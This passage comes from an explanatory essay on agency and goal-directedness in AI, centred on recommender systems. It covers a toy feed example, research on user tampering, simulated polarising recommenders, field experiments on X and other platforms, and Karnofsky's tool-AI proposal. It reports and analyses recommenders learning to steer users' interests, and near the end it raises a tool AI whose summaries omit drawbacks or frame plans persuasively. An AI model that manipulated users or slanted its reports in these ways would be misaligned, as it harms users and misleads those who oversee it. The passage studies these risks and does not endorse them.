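A further experiment separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the mouse receives cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese and no longer affects whether it gets any.

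The same experiments work on the two-state feed. The table shows what each system recommends to a user in N with five rounds left, after engineers retrained it on the new behaviour.

| Change in how users behave | One-step ranker | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Calm | Angry |
| In N, they watch calm videos for 6 minutes instead of 10 | **Angry**, since 8 is more than 6 | Angry |
| In H, they watch angry videos for 9 minutes instead of 20 | Calm | **Calm**, since 50 minutes is more than any route through H now gives |
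| Angry videos no longer move them to H | Calm | **Calm**, since 10 minutes a round is more than 8 |

Both systems adapt to changes in watch time, although they respond to different changes. Only the planner adapts when angry videos stop changing the user's state. By this definition, the planner's influence on that state is goal-directed and the one-step ranker's is not. But the planner influences the user's state only as a means to watch time. If people watched for as long in H as in N, whether angry videos changed their state would no longer affect the planner's choices.

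In the second row, after that change, the one-step ranker also shows angry videos and sends users into H. But it would show the same videos if they had no such effect, so moving users is a side effect. Two feeds can therefore have the same effect on people even though only one of them selects videos because of that effect. A ranker that predicts minutes over the next two videos would also pass the planner's test. If angry videos stopped moving users, two of them would bring in 16 minutes and two calm ones 20, so it would switch to calm ones.

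Engineers can find it hard to tell which kind of system they have built. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. They thought this would remove any incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether it does depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, it will reflect how earlier users changed after seeing recommendations. If those users had changed differently, the predictions and recommendations would also be different, so the system is still adapting to its own influence on people.

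### Where the adapting happens

The phrase "after engineers have retrained it" matters because the planner's learned numbers are fixed once training ends. If angry videos stopped moving users tomorrow, the planner would keep recommending them. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that such a trained system is generally not an agent by itself, but that the system and its training process together are one.

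They treat the thermostat the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would turn on the cooling whenever the room was too cold. It would not adapt, but designers who knew about the cooling unit would have built it differently. So the thermostat is an agent only in combination with its designers.

This may seem to support the tool view, because the goal of 20 degrees belongs to the designers. Likewise, the feed's goal of more minutes comes from the company. But designers can adapt a thermostat only if they understand what has changed. Retraining adapts the planner automatically, even if none of the engineers has heard of H, so the system can find a means to its goal without anyone having to understand it.

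Sometimes the system that adapts has to include people as well as training. Pinterest rewards its models when users save images because its staff found that saving predicts whether users return. If users began to save different images, retraining would adapt the models. But if saving stopped predicting return, the models would keep optimizing for saves until someone at Pinterest noticed. The models and their training are therefore an agent with respect to saves, but only the company as a whole is an agent with respect to users' return.

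A search-based chess program can adapt further by itself. If bishops moved like rooks, someone would have to enter the new rule, but the program would then work out new moves that nobody had designed. A language-model agent may need only a sentence describing the change, which is also how one would tell a person.

| System | Do goals predict much that a simpler description misses? | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? |
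|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Only if its designers do |
| Chess program | Yes, in practice | Yes, once someone enters the new rules |
| One-step feed | No | After retraining, to changes in the next response |
| Two-state planner | Very little | After retraining, also to changes in how videos affect the user |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Often straight away, but not reliably |

### An experiment with a useless key

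The last entry in the table draws on an experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a small open model from OpenAI a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key. In others, the researchers left the key but removed the door.

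The model fetched the key in every run with a door and in 17% of runs without one. This comes close to a test of the causal definition, though Arghal and colleagues did not design it as one. When the key stopped being useful, the model mostly stopped collecting it, with no retraining. But the adaptation was incomplete, and the model still tended to go for keys it didn't need. In the mazes without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key.

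Mistakes in such experiments are hard to interpret. The model chose the best move less often in mazes that were larger and had more walls. This could mean that it was less committed to the goal in hard mazes, or only that it was worse at finding the way. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right.

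Arghal and colleagues also used probes to examine the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So a wrong move may come from a mistaken belief about the maze rather than a weak goal. After the model reasoned in words, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

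This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but a system can represent where the goal is without wanting to get there, as a spectator watching the maze could. The case for a goal depends on the model both representing the square and moving towards it from many starting points, changing its route when the obstacles change.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Several researchers want to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Building on Dennett, Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a candidate goal. The score is lowest for a system that acts at random and highest for one that always takes the single best action.

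*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. Some of its objections are technical. If a maze has no cheese, or every path leads to the same black hole, all actions are equally good, so a mouse desperately looking for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. Researchers can deal with some of these cases by first measuring what the system can do, as Everitt and colleagues did with language models, and then checking whether it uses that ability.

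A deeper problem is how to state the goal precisely. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. The planner's behaviour fits "maximise minutes", but it also fits "get users into H as soon as possible". Experiments could distinguish these goals if, for example, angry videos in H held people for only 9 minutes. A planner with the first goal would then stop using those videos, while one with the second would not. But no experiment can distinguish two goals that always go together. If the company shows one advertisement for every minute of video, maximising minutes and maximising advertisements are the same policy.

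Looking inside a system may not settle whether it really has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways that there is no common trace to find. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that one can't easily read the task off the numbers of many separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues instead decoded the activity of one model as it worked. It may be possible to locate a goal in one model even if no general method can find goals in all of them.

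Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice after the same cheese. What the first should do depends on what it expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of a feed whose users are also adapting to it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that it doesn't show the mice have no goals. They think a score measures how well a chosen model fits a system, and they don't object to using it as one tool among others. They would rather watch how systems behave over time in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems want.

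### Relative or unreal?

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take four conditions for agency from biology and philosophy and argue, more generally, that applying any of them requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person feeling the way with a stick, which could be part of the person or of the world |
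| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include | A wall that falls over because a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | The thermostat stuck at 20 degrees |
| It adapts in pursuit of the goal | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

The feed fits this account well. Its boundary could enclose the trained model, the model and its training, or the whole company. The trained planner treats users in N and H differently as the rounds run out, which counts as adapting if any response to the user does, but not if only changes in the rule do. Kenton and colleagues agree that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes. For example, if the investigator leaves out a system's ultimate goal, the method will label one of that goal's causes as the goal instead.

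People in the industry also frame agents in different ways. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions that two leading companies use. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that completes a task by following a fixed script could satisfy OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

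Agency's dependence on a frame does not show that it is unreal, since velocity also depends on a frame. A passenger walking forward through a train that is going at 100 km/h may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is the one true speed, but there is only one right answer once the frame is specified.

Whether a system is an agent depends partly on where its boundary is drawn, just as a passenger's speed depends on what it is measured against. "The feed is an agent" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "the passenger is moving at 5 km/h". "The planner, with its retraining, adapts to whether angry videos change users" is complete because it specifies the boundary, and an experiment could show that it is false. People who draw the boundary in different places can still agree on all the facts. They can also agree on comparisons, because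 under each of the boundaries above, if the one-step ranker adapts to its effect on users, the planner does too.

The comparison with velocity has limits. Physicists have a formula for converting speeds from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave even a precise definition of their frames to later work. Deciding which goals are meaningful is also more like deciding how tall a person must be to count as tall than like choosing a frame. Height is real even though there is no single right cutoff for being tall.

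The right boundary depends on what a person needs to predict, and some choices will lead to false predictions. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is therefore too strong for most practical purposes. A user predicting what the feed will do tonight should draw the boundary around the trained model. A regulator predicting what will happen if the law makes angry videos less gripping should include the retraining, because the feed will have adapted by next month.

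### The argument from ignorance

Someone may accept all this and still suspect that we talk about a machine's goals only because we don't understand it. Holtgrave's *An Agent or a Tool?* turns this suspicion into an argument. If a man burns his hair because he doesn't know how to use a toaster, saying that the toaster did it is a bad explanation.

Holtgrave's main example is a painter who buys a robot. At first its pictures are nothing like what the painter had in mind. With practice, the painter learns which instructions lead to which results, and the robot becomes an instrument, like a brush. Visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the picture. Holtgrave thinks they would credit the painter if they knew what the painter knows. When a person and a machine produce something together, the machine "may only be an agent in light of our ignorance".

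One could object that nobody understands a large neural network in the way the painter understands the robot. Holtgrave replies that the knowledge he has in mind is practical. Photographers don't need to know the physics of a camera to get the picture they want. It also doesn't matter if the results vary, because an artist can throw dice and fully intend to leave the outcome to chance.

This is persuasive about an illustrator who examines every image before using it, but less so about a feed, which makes millions of selections that no person sees. The idea of practical knowledge also has a problem. An experienced editor knows how to brief a particular writer and usually gets the article she wants, but this doesn't make the writer a tool. Much of her knowledge may be about what the writer cares about. Similarly, the painter may get good results because she has learned what the robot tries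 to do with an instruction. Holtgrave could answer that the writer is an agent in the full human sense and the robot only in a weaker one. But then the argument depends on the robot's agency being weaker, and the painter's knowledge adds little.

The two-state planner is a good test because we know everything about it and can do all its sums on paper. It is still true that the planner shows the angry video because doing so leads to H, and this explanation correctly predicts what it will do if angry videos stop leading to H and we retrain it. Here the explanation comes from understanding how the planner works.

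*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a definition of agency that assumes we know exactly how a system's internal states change. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see everything that matters.) The system is an agent if we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs that change with new information as Bayes' rule requires, and if it always takes the best action given its beliefs and some goal. The beliefs can be false, as long as the system reasons consistently from them.

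Biehl and Virgo's definition of agency doesn't appeal to anyone's ignorance, but it does badly on the familiar examples. If the reward is zero for everything, every action is the best one, so a thermostat counts as an agent unless we exclude such empty goals. If we do exclude them, a language-model agent probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't revise its estimates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one way to answer the question and expect there to be others.

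List's account of causes as difference-makers suggests a different reply to the argument from ignorance. Even a scientist who could follow every neuron in a voter's brain would miss something without knowing her opinion of the motion, because changing her vote would require changing that opinion. List adds that we usually influence people more effectively by giving them information or reasons than by acting directly on their brains. Goals are indispensable here for identifying what would make a difference, even when no data is missing.

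Research can find out whether the same holds for a given machine. Engineers may discover that they can predict and change a model's behaviour better through some lower-level feature than by thinking about its goals. Talk of its goals would then have been a sign of ignorance, as Holtgrave expects. The opposite happened in the maze experiment. Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model and found information about its position and destination, as an explanation by goals would lead one to expect.

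### Whether agency requires life

Nothing so far rules out machines simply for being machines. Some biologists and philosophers would rule them out, because they think only living things have goals of their own.

Their best argument starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. If it doesn't find any, it eventually falls apart, so sugar is good for it whether or not anybody interprets it that way. The bacterium also produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It therefore seems to supply two of the choices that Abel and colleagues think an observer has to make, the boundary and the goal. A thermostat, by contrast, is no better off at 20 degrees than at 10, and nothing happens to the two-state planner if it brings in 50 minutes instead of 88. List quotes the biologist Keith Farnsworth, who says that the main obstacle to free will in today's robots is that they are not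 "a Kantian whole", which roughly means a thing whose parts produce and sustain one another, as an animal's organs do.

The argument explains well why a bacterium's goals don't depend on us, but it is less convincing as a reason to require self-maintenance for all agency. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it isn't trying to do anything. People often pursue goals unrelated to staying alive, and a hunger striker pursues one that works against it. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that biologists can explain how bacteria behave and how flatworms regrow lost parts without mentioning intentions or representations. Self-maintenance may be one source of goals among others.

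The requirement would not permanently exclude machines, because the argument is about how a system's parts depend on one another, not what they are made of. A robot that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts would meet much of the requirement.

### Whether agency requires consciousness

The strongest case that having goals requires consciousness starts from the difficulty of stating a goal precisely. Many descriptions of a goal fit what a mouse or a planner does, and there may be no fact about which is correct. But a person who wants a particular piece of cheese seems to know that she wants that piece and not just any cheese. Some philosophers think her thoughts get their definite content from conscious experience. If they are right, a system without experience has no definite goals. It also couldn't choose between options, because nothing would settle what its options were.

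People are often unsure what they want. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a therapist who tells a client that she is really looking for recognition. If the therapist is right, the client has been acting on a goal that she wasn't aware of, so conscious experience doesn't seem to have made the goal clear to her.

Companies are another difficulty for the view that having goals requires consciousness. Economists explain what firms do by their goals, and List argues that well-organised firms are agents with choices and control over what they do. Yet few people think that a firm has a consciousness of its own, separate from its staff's. A defender of the requirement can say that a firm has goals only because conscious people work there. But nobody at the company may have the goal of moving users to H, and then this reply doesn't explain whose goal it is.

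*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* separates functional autonomy, which present AI systems can have, from strong free will and moral responsibility, and requires consciousness only for the last two. The paper is a critique of List, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. According to the abstract on Neuroscience News, Martela, who builds on List's theory, attributes only "functional free will" to language-model agents, based on observing what they do.

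*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a demanding concept of agency, in which an agent uses a model of the world to deliberate. It too allows that other fields may need other concepts, for example when biologists study self-maintenance or engineers study thermostats.

Which concept is needed depends on the question. Consciousness matters a great deal to whether a system can suffer or deserves blame, but much less to an engineer who wants to stop the planner from sending users into H. If she removes the angry videos but keeps the objective, retraining will favour any other kind of video that has the same effect. To anticipate this, she needs to know what the system adapts to, which she can find out without knowing whether it is conscious.

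## Whether recommender systems steer their users

We can say exactly what the two-state feed adapts to because its table lists how users respond to every video. Nobody has such a table for real people. Yet many people regard feeds as agents because they think feeds change their users in order to get more out of them. This idea combines three claims:

- Influence: feeds change what people do, believe or want.
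- Incentive: some changes in users would increase the quantity that a feed is trained to maximise.
- Learned steering: a feed has come to select items because they change users in ways that increase this quantity.

Each claim can be true without the next. A weather forecast influences whether people carry umbrellas, though the forecaster gains nothing from it. A dentist would earn more if her patients' teeth decayed, but that doesn't mean she tries to make them decay.

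### The recommender as a controller

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, model a recommender as a controller and the user as the system it controls. The recommender chooses what to show, the user responds, and the response both rewards the recommender and gives it information for its next choice. They assume that each side prefers, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected value, given how probable each outcome is and how much that side values it.

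The recommender's payoff depends on what the user does, so the recommender benefits from influencing the user. The two cooperate if they value the same outcomes and partly compete if they don't. Burr and colleagues classify the recommender's methods of influence by the part of the user's decision they affect.

| Method | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The user's options | A video that won't play until the user has watched an advertisement |
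| Deception | The user's estimate of what an option is worth | A misleading headline |
| Trading | The options on offer, to the benefit of both sides | A film the user wants to see, in return for a click |
| Nudging | The user's biases and mental shortcuts | Social pressure to share a news item |
| Changing beliefs | The user's probabilities | Repeated posts that make a fringe opinion seem mainstream |
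| Changing values | How much the user values each outcome | A habit that becomes an addiction |

The last two are "second-order effects", which build up over a long time and may be unintended. In the two-state example, showing an angry video to a user already in H may be an ordinary trade, but moving a user from N to H is a second-order effect because it changes how long the user will watch each kind of video.

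"Control" here means only what it means when a thermostat controls a room, and a controller can fail. Users also influence the recommender, since their clicks determine what it shows next. But the influence is unequal, because designers fix the recommender's objective, while using it can change what the user values. Clicks also don't show why a person clicked, so a recommender that learns from them may come to exploit a weakness while appearing to serve a taste.

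The model explains why a recommender might benefit from changing someone. It doesn't show that any recommender has learned to do so.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make the incentive more precise. They describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, which has five parts:

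- the states, which record how the user responded to recent recommendations
- the actions, which are the items the system can recommend
- the rewards, such as one point per click
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action
- the discount factor γ

This description leaves out something important. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden interests to a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A recommendation can then lead to reward by two routes:

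recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → user's later interests → later click → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. The second gives it what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive: the system's choice can affect its reward by affecting the user's interests. User tampering is "learnable" if some change in those interests would also raise the expected reward. The second route doesn't affect a one-step ranker's objective, because that objective excludes the later reward.

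A system "exploits" user tampering if at least one of its recommendations differs from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. This is close to the causal definition of an agent, with the user's interests as what the system adapts to.

The definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose people tire of cat videos if they see too many, and a recommender learns to space them out. This counts as tampering because the recommender would have shown cat videos continuously if nobody tired of them, even though spacing them out only keeps users from getting tired of them. We can use the definition to determine whether a system responds to its effects on people, but not whether those effects are bad.

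### A simulated recommender that polarises people

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to find out whether a learning system would use the second route. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Its data include how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked on, but not the user's politics.

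The recommender was trained on five invented users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. The "centrist" starts with a 40% chance for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others. The crucial assumption is that an article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. Each such article multiplies that probability by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 75%. The assumption comes from research in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more polarised.

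The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist ones, which helped to reveal the user's politics.
2. For the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on.
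3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, mainly centrist articles. It also used the same three stages on more extreme users who were not in its training.

A simple calculation shows why the switch comes partway through. Suppose one right-wing article raises the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones by 5%, from 0.40 to 0.42. Showing it instead of a left-wing article loses 0.30 clicks on average and gains 0.02 on each left-wing article that follows, so it increases total clicks only if more than 15 such articles are still to come.

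The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can learn to benefit from changing people, even when it isn't given the information that people can change. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to change in this way, so the result isn't evidence that real people do. They call their model of polarisation greatly simplified and say that it contributes less to our understanding of what would happen on a real platform.

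The danger is harder to judge because a cruder strategy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks in the simulation. A company could therefore give up the polarising strategy while losing few clicks. But a real system, with millions of items and noisy data, might also never learn the polarising strategy, because its advantage is so small. The simulation used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, and the versions that large platforms need have no such guarantee.

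In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) later ran a simulation that deliberately rewarded recommenders for changing users' political beliefs. Sparr wanted to warn about future misuse and did not claim that such manipulation was happening or already possible. In such misuse, the operator would intend the steering, and the recommender would be a tool for achieving it.

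### What platforms reward

Some companies have published enough to show that the incentive exists outside simulations. The YouTube model that Ie and colleagues tested counted engagement on the user's next visit when scoring a video, so a video that made someone watch more next time would have scored higher. Pinterest rewards behaviour that predicts whether people return. These rewards favour changes in users that increase use, whether or not the companies want their users to change.

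It is much less clear whether such changes produced the gains companies report. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines another published YouTube system, which uses reinforcement learning to choose candidate videos. One of its components raised watch time by 0.85%, and another nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the usual top ranks. The system was designed on the assumption that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow. But according to the survey, the YouTube researchers never isolated this effect, so the gains may have come simply from a better selection of videos.

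The same is true of the live test by Ie and colleagues. Their new model may have better matched videos to people's existing tastes or changed those tastes.

### Experiments on real feeds

Recommendations affect what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that engagement on Netflix would fall by 16% if the company recommended titles at random, and that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. But matching titles to the right people explained about seven times as much of the difference in viewing as exposure alone did. A recommender can therefore have a large effect on viewing mostly by finding things that people already like.

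*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a feed also changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

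The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant effect |
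| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The asymmetry probably arose because people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would have continued to see even in a chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off likewise kept following the accounts they already followed. Personality may also play a part, since anyone using the chronological feed at the start had chosen it over the default.

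This helps to explain some earlier null results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers working with Meta had changed Facebook and Instagram feeds in several ways, such as removing reshared posts or restoring chronological order, without detectably changing political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning an algorithm off can fail to reverse its earlier effects.

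The experiment is strong evidence that X's feed influenced some people's opinions, but little evidence that the feed had learned to polarise them. Switching the algorithm on didn't make people more hostile to the other party. The feed also didn't follow the pattern in the simulation, where users on both sides first got articles from their opponents. X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for everyone, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although they saw more from the other side.

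Changing how a feed ranks hostile political posts can change how users feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 people took part during the 2024 American election campaign. Seeing fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility made them feel less negative about the other party, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The shift was about as large as the one that normally occurs over three years in the United States.

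Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 users over six months. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, while another added news from reliable sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and they slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms. The extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effects.

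Under the five rankings tested, average time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, as one would expect if those feeds already maximised time. But time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's feed made people hostile because hostile people stay longer, a ranking that reduced hostility should have reduced time on X. The increase is an average, and one of the five rankings significantly reduced time on X, so the result doesn't rule out such a link. But it suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise the time these people spent on the site.

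### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

One of China's largest short-video platforms accidentally produced a more lasting change in use. In the spring of 2022, it ran a week-long campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late. Between one and five in the morning, the platform raised the clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of its users until each had been shown one.

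Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the group that got the boost. During the campaign, that group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the other group's. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, it was still 3.6% higher. Total use was 2.18% higher during the campaign, and the difference lasted for about six more weeks.

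Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender information it would not otherwise have collected. If a system underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows them any, so the error goes uncorrected. The campaign made the system show celebrities anyway. When people watched, the system used that data to change what it recommended afterwards.

In support of this, they found that the feed shifted most towards the kinds of videos that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, attracted no extra viewing. The researchers also found that people became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, and not especially in those related to celebrities, so the clips probably didn't have their effect mainly by advertising celebrity content.

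The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from changes in the feed and didn't observe the model being updated. Some details fit it less well. Gaming videos gained more than celebrity videos. The estimated effects were largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the researchers expected, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The estimated 93% rise in late-night use among those who saw a clip because of the boost is also surprisingly large for one video of under thirty seconds.

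If the explanation is right, the campaign mainly changed the recommender, which then served tastes that people already had. This doesn't require the recommender to plan. The platform scores each video by predicting users' responses to it, as X does. The engineers set out to reduce late-night use but increased it, and the system didn't need to represent sleep or the campaign's purpose to produce that result.

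### How a ranker can change people without planning

The one-step ranker in the two-state example shows calm videos to users in N. Suppose the platform picks one video in ten at random to collect data. Half of these are angry, so a user in N has a 5% chance each round of seeing an angry video and moving to H. Once the ranker has data on people in H, it correctly predicts that they will watch angry videos for 20 minutes, and shows them more.

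After 14 rounds, just over half of the users have moved to H, and after 60 rounds, about 95% have. The planner would have moved all of them in the first round, but nearly everyone ends up watching angry videos under both systems, even though the one-step ranker never selected a video because of its effect on later behaviour.

This drift depends on the assumption that nothing moves users back. If a calm video returned a user in H to N, the random calm videos would offset the random angry ones, and in the long run about half of the users would be in each state. A feed can therefore change people, whatever its objective, because some changes are easier to make than to reverse. A real example may be the accounts that people followed on X, which they seldom unfollowed after switching the algorithm off.

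A company can also select for such changes without knowing it. Suppose it tests two one-step rankers for five rounds. One is accurate, and the other wrongly predicts that users in N will watch angry videos for 11 minutes. The mistaken ranker therefore shows these users an angry video first, which moves them to H. The accurate ranker brings in 50 minutes of viewing and the mistaken one 88, so the company adopts the mistaken one. Neither ranker plans, and nobody at the company needs to know about H. But the company chose this ranker because of its effect on users, so the company's testing has steered them even though the ranker did not.

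Krueger and colleagues, whose work Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, studied a similar effect in a method that trains many models and keeps the more successful ones. They also noted that a system can shift its audience without changing any individual, by attracting more people who are easy to recommend to. If a platform's average user has become angrier, for example, the platform may have made its users angry or driven calm users away.

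### Finding out whether a feed has learned to steer

The experiments support the influence claim, though the effects on political attitudes are small and vary between platforms. Published designs support the incentive claim for some systems at YouTube and Pinterest. Only simulations have directly demonstrated learned steering. Crook's argument about compulsive viewing doesn't depend on learned steering, because a system can be adversarial in his sense without having learned to change anyone.

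Platforms could look for learned steering by checking for recommendations that earn less immediate reward than an available alternative. The planner gives up two minutes of viewing when it shows an angry video to a user in N, and the simulated recommender showed right-wing articles to people who seldom clicked on them. A one-step ranker makes such choices only by mistake or at random, so a platform that knows how often its feed picks at random could check whether these choices occur more often than that. It could also check whether they disappear when engineers shorten the period over which the system counts rewards. These checks would miss steering that doesn't reduce immediate reward. For example, if users in N watched angry videos for 11 minutes, the planner could move them to H without losing any viewing time.

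A more direct test would compare people who had spent several months with a planner to people who had spent several months with a one-step ranker. Moving both groups to the same recommender and seeing who watched more wouldn't be enough, because the recommender would still have different records of the two groups. As the bedtime campaign suggests, those records could keep their feeds different even if the people were the same. A chronological feed would have a similar problem if the groups had come to follow different accounts.

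The platform would therefore have to show both groups the same fixed set of videos. If the group that had used the planner watched the angry videos for longer than the group that had used the ranker, the planner had probably changed its users more. To find out whether the planner chose videos because they would change users in this way, engineers would need to retrain it on data in which that change no longer led to more viewing, and see whether it stopped choosing them. Outside researchers can reorder posts with a browser extension, but only the platforms can retrain their systems.

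## Whether a capable system can be kept a tool

If a platform found that its feed had learned to steer people, it could replace the feed with a system that only advises them. This would help only if the advisory system could do the feed's job and remained advisory after people came to depend on it. Every proposal to build AI only as a tool has to meet both conditions.

### Showing an answer instead of acting on it

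In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very capable AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought the program had no reason to trick him, because it wasn't trying to maximise anything. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, quotes his proposal at length and criticises it.

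He described tools and agents as programs with two steps:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would most increase some quantity | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives | Carry out the action |

Programmers can choose either version of step 2 if they keep the steps separate, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all software. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best answers with a score for each.

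A tool version of the two-state planner would show a user in state N that an angry video would probably lead to 88 minutes of watching and a calm one to 50, because the angry video would change what held their attention afterwards. Many people would then choose the calm video. An ordinary feed shows the video it selects without the calculation. It is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, even though it only puts things on a screen, because showing the video is the action it calculated.

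Karnofsky's proposal depends heavily on the summary in step 2. Gwern cites the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who noted that a summary might omit a drawback people would care about, or describe a plan in the most attractive way. Karnofsky expected tools to make mistakes, but not to deceive anyone on purpose. Gwern is less confident, because a program that finds good plans may contain a planner that discovers dangerous means of its own. He considered this risk mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

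### The cost of waiting for a person

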